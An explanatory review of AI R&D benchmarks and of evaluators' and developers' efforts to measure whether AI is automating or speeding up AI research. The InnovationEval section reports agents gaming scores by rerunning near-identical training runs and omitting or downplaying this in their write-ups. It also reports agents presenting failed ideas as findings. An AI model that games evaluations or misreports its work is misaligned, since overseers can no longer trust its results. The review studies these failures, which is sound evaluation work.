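Percentages from tests with different yardsticks are therefore not comparable, even when the tests cover similar work.

### The best published result

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks taken from 17 machine learning papers. Each task has a dataset, a measure of success and the best published score, called the state of the art. The tasks include solving short maths word problems, forecasting time series and predicting the properties of molecules. The team, mostly from Meta, first built about 100 tasks. They checked each state-of-the-art score against the paper it came from, replaced it if they found a better one, and kept the 20 most suitable tasks.

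The agent gets a description, the data and the scoring program, but no starting code. It has 24 hours and one H200 graphics processor. Nobody tells the agent the record or the method used to set it. Each agent attempted every task at least ten times.

Because the tasks use different measures, AIRS-Bench converts each result s to a common scale in two steps. The first measures how close the result is to the best possible one, s_opt, on a logarithmic scale:

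φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

The second compares it with the published record and with the worst result that any agent produced on the task:

score = [φ(s) − φ(s_worst)] / [φ(s_record) − φ(s_worst)]

The worst result scores 0, the record scores 1, and anything better than the record scores above 1. On the logarithmic scale, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% earns the same credit as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, since both cut errors to a tenth.

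For the maths word problems, the record is 94.2%. If the worst run had solved 50% of them, the scores would be:

| Accuracy | Score without the logarithm | AIRS-Bench score | AIRS-Bench score if the worst run had solved 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 94.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 97% | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| 99% | 1.11 | 1.82 | 1.64 |

The logarithm spreads out the results above the record, which would otherwise be close together. But as with other logarithmic scores, a handful of questions can move the score a lot near the optimum, and a perfect result would score infinity. The last column shows that the zero point also depends on which agents took part, so one very bad run changes everyone else's score.

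Agents beat the record on four of the 20 tasks but did not reach the best possible score on any of those four. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents, and only 1.58% of the combinations of agent and task exceeded the record. The best average score was 0.40. About 45% of all runs failed to produce a valid submission and counted as 0, so the averages reflect reliability as well as quality.

The team also calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the published records as an extra player. The records got 1,674 points and the highest-rated agent got 1,146. That gap means the agent would be expected to win about 4.6% of its comparisons with the records:

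1 / (1 + 10^(528/400)) ≈ 0.046

These results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, because the models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models, all far behind the current ones. The scaffold also made a large difference. The average score for o3-mini rose from 0.17 with a single attempt at a solution to 0.39 with a search that kept revising its best solution.

A published record also differs from a timed expert's score in ways that can make it harder or easier for an agent to beat. The people who set the record chose their own hardware and schedule, and the record on the word problems comes from a method for large language models. The agents could use models from the internet, but the newest one in the store the testers prepared for them dates from 2021. Some records, however, may be weak because few people were still working on the dataset, so beating them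 would take less skill.

Records also change. An agent with 95% on the word problems is above the state of the art now, but would fall below it if someone published 96%. A claim that an agent "beats the state of the art" therefore needs a date. The papers behind the records are public, so a model's training data may include the winning method even though the testers withheld it.

### The best possible score

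The top of the scale in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) is a perfect score, which doesn't change when someone publishes a better method. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds AI systems. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the benchmark on December 2, 2026. The 45 tasks, from about 60 AI researchers, cover ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing models and making them run more efficiently.

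Every task starts from a working solution, the baseline. The agent has up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, or the equivalent on several. It can test its changes on a validation script as often as it likes, but the score comes from a hidden test:

score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 points out of a possible 89, so it has closed 71% of the gap:

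(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) ≈ 0.71

Each of the 13 models attempted every task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents did better on infrastructure and on post-training, the further training that follows. Yi and Gosai attribute many of the failures to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts.

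GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9. The scale can therefore still distinguish two closely related models, with a lot of room above both scores.

How much of that room is usable is unclear. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best "isn't always achievable", and this probably matters most in pre-training. A language model's loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every next word. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0 and the best research team in the world could get it down to 2.8 within the computing limit. That team would score

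100 × (3.0 − 2.8) / (3.0 − 0) ≈ 6.7

If the pre-training tasks are like this, 6.2% could be close to the practical ceiling, but it would be a very poor result if people could reach 50%. The most direct way to find out would be to have people attempt the tasks under the same limits, but Yi and Gosai report no such attempts. The 29.7% average and the average on PaperBenchX have the same problem.

The low average is also partly due to how Scale AI chose the tasks. Before a task enters the benchmark, four leading agents attempt it, and two reviewers then check that it is still hard for such models. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing agents, but they would probably score higher on a random sample of AI research tasks.

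Results below the baseline score negative, down to −100, and the penalty depends on how high the baseline is. An agent that lowers accuracy from a baseline of 90% to 80% scores −100, while one that lowers it from 11% to zero scores only about −12. An invalid submission scores 0, which is higher than the score for a valid one that makes the baseline slightly worse.

People can be placed on this kind of scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how much of the gap to perfect safety performance different training methods closed, across ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Some methods were developed by agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and others by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best of the agents' methods beat the researchers' methods. Choosing the best of many automated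 attempts favours the agents, as it does with best-of-k, but the human results show how far expert level is below a perfect score.

RSI Bench's limit of 12 hours on one processor also restricts what it can measure, because the benefits of some ideas only appear in long training runs. That limit is very small by the standards of AI companies. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, plans an index that scores agents against the human training recipe they start from. Its sample pre-training task needs 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 1,500 times RSI Bench's limit. Most testers could not afford to give each of 13 models three attempts at a task that size.

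### A human discovery the model has not seen

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, built a test called InnovationEval around a discovery that people had already made but that was new to the models. The discovery is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test's first results.

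GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Their score is the share of the human improvement they achieved:

share = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

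A share of 100% would mean the agent had found a method as useful as SDPO, the human result, and a better method would score above 100%.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much slower its method made training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the existing method solves 50% of the test problems and SDPO solves 60% after ten hours of training. A slower method that solves 51.5% after ten hours and 53.5% after 20 hours achieves 15% of the gain in equal training time, or 35% if the testers ignore the time.

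Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from whichever happened to come out well. The logs show they knew this would make the scores misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out entirely. Owen and Bye excluded these gains. Without the logs, a reader would have had a much higher opinion of both methods.

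#### What happens when newer models know the discovery

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the technique in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

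These scores can't be placed on the same trend line as the earlier ones. A rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could mean the newer model is more inventive, or just that it remembered the answer. Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of Astra's score.

The newer results still show that part of the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea. Even models that knew the method failed to match the original paper's score, and Fable 5 also failed when the testers gave it the paper's text.

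To test later models fairly, Epoch will need a discovery made after their training data ends. The new discovery may be easier or harder than SDPO, so a change in scores could come from the discovery instead of the models. Running the older models on it too would help separate the two, since they haven't seen it either, but each run costs thousands of dollars in compute. Epoch has tested only one discovery so far, so it is also unclear how much of the 15% depends on the choice of SDPO.

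A published discovery is a demanding yardstick for people too. Researchers try many ideas that don't work, and the ones that work are much more likely to become papers. If ten good teams had each received 3,000 processor hours and the same assignment, most would probably have fallen short of SDPO. The agents' 15% is far below the result of one successful human project, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical human attempt.

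### Expert judgement of open-ended work

All three yardsticks above need a result that a program can measure, which many research questions don't have. For example, a paper may have to explain why something happens, and choosing what to measure is then part of the work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the result instead. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, and the paper's authors then review its work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

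The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One examines the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other develops a way to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data the model is meant for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional money for computing and full web access.

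The authors rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | Models for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. When an idea failed, they presented the failure as a substantial finding despite the thin evidence.

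The agents also handled their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and no reviewer recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

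These reviewers were less independent than those at an ordinary conference. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were so clearly poor that this is unlikely to have changed the outcome. The team also repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused them, but two papers are a very small sample.

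Blind review would keep reviewers from knowing that an AI wrote the paper, but its results are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets accepted.

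Expert scores are hard to compare over time as well. If a new agent gets 3 out of 6 on another paper next year, the difference could come from the agent, the question or a more generous reviewer. The original questions also lose their value once the papers are online, as the personas paper already is. Each evaluation takes an expert days, so averaging over 50 of them is impractical.

#### METR's judgement tasks

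METR, which built RE-Bench, has started to use shorter tasks that also depend on judgement. It published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, one task was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

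Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than what METR's researchers would need for their own work. Newsroom America doesn't explain where METR set the bar, so "above the bar" is not good evidence that the designs were useful. The comparison with the previous year does suggest that the models improved.

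This fits METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker on problems that required strategic judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that can't be checked easily.

### Longer tasks and the time they take people

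METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, extends above expert level by keeping human working time as the unit and using longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the length of task leading models can complete has doubled every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a benchmark whose longest task takes 16 hours would need a 128-hour task a year later. The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

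As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation begins with an estimate of how long a human expert needs for each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. In its usual form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.8, an agent would succeed on about 75% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks.

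The estimate is most precise when many tasks have lengths close to the horizon. Short tasks add almost nothing once agents nearly always pass them. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. The model also passed 94% of those that take roughly 16 minutes to an hour, so the easy tasks gave almost no further information about it. The post calls for tasks that take 16 hours to five days.

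In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This was still too few for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the collection as nearly saturated. The scale itself has no upper limit, but here saturation makes the interval very wide.

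#### When few people have done the task

Cotra also notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much this matters. METR normally uses the average time of the people who succeeded, or a rough estimate when nobody did. It treats the average as exact even if it comes from only a few attempts.

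Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two experts finish a task in 10 and 14 hours, and a third gives up after 20. The successful attempts average 12 hours, but the third expert would have needed more than 20, so the average for all three is more than about 14.7 hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

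The errors could be larger, because people differ a lot in how quickly they work. If all of the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean anything from about five to 28 hours, even without the statistical uncertainty.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is too low by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

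This protection fails if the error grows with task length. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who finish faster than a typical expert. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. METR would underestimate the horizons of the newest models the most, and true progress would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

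Even accurate human times don't provide a uniform scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR's method assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of how difficulty changes with human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

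### What human baselines for long tasks cost

Measuring more of the human times directly would reduce the guesswork, but the cost rises with the length of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that take an expert 32 hours each, and two people have to complete every task:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

The 3,200 hours equal 400 eight-hour working days. Labour costs for RE-Bench reported on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution work out at about $230 an hour. At that rate, 3,200 hours would cost about $740,000. Testers also have to pay for failed attempts. If a third of all attempts fail after a similar amount of work, two successes per task would take 4,800 hours and cost more than $1.1 million. This doesn't include designing the tasks, recruiting the experts or renting the computers.

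Two people per task would still give only a rough time for each task. If one person's time typically differs from the average expert's by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. Using four people would reduce that to about 1.5, at twice the cost. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out across 50 tasks, but a shared bias, such as from hiring unusually fast people, does not.

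The benchmark would also become outdated quickly. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, the equivalent tasks a year later would take 256 hours each, or more than six working weeks. Two successful attempts at each would need 25,600 hours and cost about $5.9 million at the same rate, before counting failures. Few experts could take that much time away from their jobs, so those who agreed might not be the ones the testers most wanted to measure.

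## What does an above-expert score show about AI's ability to do AI research?

An above-expert score shows that an agent can do the kind of task in the benchmark. AI research also involves choosing a problem, noticing misleading results and dropping ideas that don't work. An agent that passes the benchmark may still fail at these other parts, and it can't do the whole job if it fails at a necessary one.

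Developers have therefore used these benchmarks mainly as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a model that had it would be unlikely to score so low. The benchmarks can't provide this evidence once models score well.

### Why passing changes so little

Take an invented test. Before running it, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model can automate AI research. A model with that ability passes the test 98% of the time. A model without it still passes 80% of the time, because the test covers only well-defined engineering. Among 1,000 such models:

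- 100 can automate research, of which 98 pass and 2 fail;
- 900 cannot, of which 720 pass and 180 fail.

Of the 182 models that fail, only two have the ability, so a fail cuts the chance from 10% to about 1%. Of the 818 that pass, 98 have it, so a pass raises the chance only to about 12%:

0.10 × 0.98 / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The result depends heavily on how often models without the ability pass:

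| Pass rate of models without the ability | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 12% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

A new, hard test corresponds to the first row, where a pass would be alarming. In the last row, models with and without the ability pass equally often, so neither a pass nor a fail changes the evaluators' estimate.

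Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Passing five independent tests, each with the 98% and 80% pass rates, would raise the chance to 23%. But real tests tend to leave out the same skills, such as judging which question is worth asking, so passing five of them would probably raise it less.

A fail is also weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability if the testers didn't bring out its full performance. If models with the ability failed 10% of the time instead of 2%, the chance that a model that failed has the ability would be 5% instead of 1%. A poor scaffold could easily have this effect, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench showed.

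### Are evaluators running out of upper limits?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR concluded that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone.

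The wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had the same cause. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR on those results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

This matters for safety frameworks because developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its capabilities stay below some limit. New tests take so long to build that models may be able to pass them before the tests are ready. If progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 there may be no benchmark from 2026 or earlier that can rule out dangerous capabilities. Kinniment and colleagues also describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

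Plenty of hard tests still exist, but a low score on one is evidence that a model can't automate research only if a model that could would score higher. On RSI Bench, for instance, the best model closes only about 30% of the gap. RSI Bench has no human results, so good researchers might also close only about 30%, in which case the model's score wouldn't rule out that it can automate research.

Evaluators could also use problems that nobody has solved. Their solutions can't already be in training data, and several models can attempt them at the same time. However, each problem can be used only once, and a failure is hard to interpret when no human has succeeded either.

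A model with a high average score can still have a specific weakness in something essential to research. METR saw Mythos 5 misinterpret nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on poorly chosen measures of success. Partly for such reasons, METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes narrow, verifiable tasks from research in which people have to backtrack and try unconventional approaches. In the shadow evaluations, experts rejected papers by agents that had done all the engineering themselves.

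This kind of evidence takes longer to collect than a benchmark score and depends on judgement. It also can't provide reassurance forever, because if a model could do AI research, an accurate test would not find that it falls short.

### What developers use instead of test scores

Anthropic provides the most detailed examples. Its tests for AI research were already close to saturation in an earlier system card, according to wunan, and its later risk assessments have relied more on other evidence. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview still reports task results, but it also covers a staff survey and examples of the model falling short of human researchers. The July card for Claude Opus 5 covers internal measures and the model's position on a capability trend.

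#### Staff surveys

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 researchers whether the model could do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that relied on this survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no.

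Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all answered no, about 17% of all researchers could still disagree. Surveying more people would reduce that uncertainty but would not make the individual judgements more accurate. METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests had found limits and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Without this other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

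In the system card that wunan discusses, staff who use AI heavily also estimated how much faster it makes them. Their median estimate was 2 times, and the average was more than 3. wunan suspects these figures are inflated.

#### Trends in a combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. If a new model's score falls on the existing trend, this suggests that earlier models have not yet sped up progress much. The method has a delay, because a model's contribution to research can only show up in later models.

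An index can also hide a change in the ability that matters. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been specialised, without the broad skills that the index measures.

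#### Internal use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, and researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments.

These numbers show that researchers find agents useful, but agent hours and lines of code are not research results. OpenAI acknowledges this and notes that its available computing power also grew. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

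#### How evaluators and developers word their conclusions

The conclusions usually compare a model with human staff or with a rate of progress:

- On Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote in September that "we continue to assess the model's risk as low", citing its comparison with human staff.
- OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction".
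- On Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote: "We are uncertain, but think it’s unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research.

METR's judgements now rely partly on information from the developer. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran its own tests over ten business days, but only to supplement this information. It calls the assessment preliminary.

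Wording matters most when the evidence is close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

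### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR then looked directly at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is its staff's judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

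METR also thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

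Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR discloses that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

METR had some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for, but it does not replace the missing evidence.

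### Problems with the trend fit

The main public evidence is the AECI trend. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis, and other reasonable methods give central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide.

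Faster progress is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and a company then trains a much larger model that adds ten points at once. The index rises 22 points that year instead of 12, or 1.8 times the usual amount, even though the monthly pace is the same before and after the jump. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but outsiders cannot test them.

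Even if progress has accelerated, AI doing research need not be the cause. Epoch AI found that several capability measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, came out in 2024. A new training method could therefore produce a similar change in the trend. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

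Like other benchmark scores, AECI scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them, so gaining twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean twice as much progress.

The AECI evidence makes some acceleration likely, but the public data are not enough to determine its size. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which is an informed judgement that readers have to take largely on trust.

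### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has published more about how agents perform on everyday research work. In the September post, a language model classified researchers' sessions by whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Success rates rose from January to July in several difficulty groups. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes.

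Two months later, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Because these differences are so large, the average success rate depends on what researchers delegate. If they gave agents more inference code and fewer training runs to watch, the average would fall even with the same model.

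These results are more directly relevant to automating research than a medal rate on old Kaggle competitions. They are also consistent with OpenAI's "research intern", which works under human direction and does not have to finish every task alone.

Ramez Naam, an author who writes about technology, argues that they contradict influential forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He compares the companies' internal data with METR-style time horizons calculated from ECI scores:

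| Comparison at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI-based estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

AI 2027 is a widely read forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. The last row uses an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, so Naam's internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

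### Is Naam's comparison like for like?

The ratios are only partial evidence. The largest ones compare the strongest models anywhere with the models that one company's staff were using. The first row corrects for this, and its ratios are about a quarter as large. But its benchmark figures are still converted from ECI scores, not measured directly, and the conversion extends METR's scale into a range where even METR's direct estimates are very uncertain.

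The 80% success level also magnifies the difference. Real requests include some that nobody could complete as stated, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. METR's tasks are supposed to be possible. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on possible tasks, and its success rate follows METR's usual curve with β = 0.8. If 15% of real requests are impossible, its horizons become:

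| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks possible | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 15% of tasks impossible | 7.7 hours | 23 minutes |

The agent is equally capable in both rows. Impossible tasks shorten its 50% horizon by about a third and its 80% horizon by a factor of nearly six, because the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Naam's critics have raised impossible tasks as an objection. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may remove some impossible requests, but probably not all.

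The human times differ too. METR times people where it can, while OpenAI's September analysis used a language model's estimates. Someone new to a project needs time to understand the code, as the RE-Bench experts did in their first two hours, so a researcher who already knows the code would finish the same task sooner. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a researcher, an hour on its scale represents more work than an hour on METR's.

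A simpler comparison, which needs no conversion from ECI and avoids the 80% level, still supports Naam's main point. If agents complete 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably around two hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, was about 12 hours. Differences in task selection and timing could explain part of this sixfold gap, but OpenAI's newer models should have had longer horizons than Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks.

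Impossible tasks are a weaker objection to his argument about growth. If their share stays at 15%, the 80% horizon still grows at the same rate as the agent's ability. But a changing mix of tasks could slow that growth. OpenAI's September post describes researchers giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time, so agents may have improved while their assignments became harder. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend.

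Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided in real research, but his ratio of 33 does not reliably measure the gap. His data also do not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. An agent that fails half of its longer assignments can still speed up a team if people can quickly reject its failures and trying again takes little time or money.

### How to define a level above expert

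Readers can interpret an expert-level score on a scale based on human performance because somebody has worked at that level, but they have no such reference for scores above the best human result.

Test designers can extend the scale a little by using stronger human references. One level could be the best work one expert can do in a day, and the next could be what ten experts produce in a month. That would make the levels concrete, but the cost rises quickly, and the scale ends at the largest project anyone can afford to repeat. Designers could also rank agents by how often they beat each other. These ratings have no upper limit, but an agent that beats its predecessor 90% of the time may have improved only at the benchmark.

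Developers' frameworks avoid the problem by defining some levels by their effects, such as Anthropic's condition that AI has doubled the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said in its stock listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has.

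Both sides could be right about the data and still disagree, because they compare current progress with different earlier rates. METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's standard is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. Suppose progress averaged one point a month in the earlier period, with one long stretch at 1.3 points, and is now two points a month. The current rate is twice the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest stretch.

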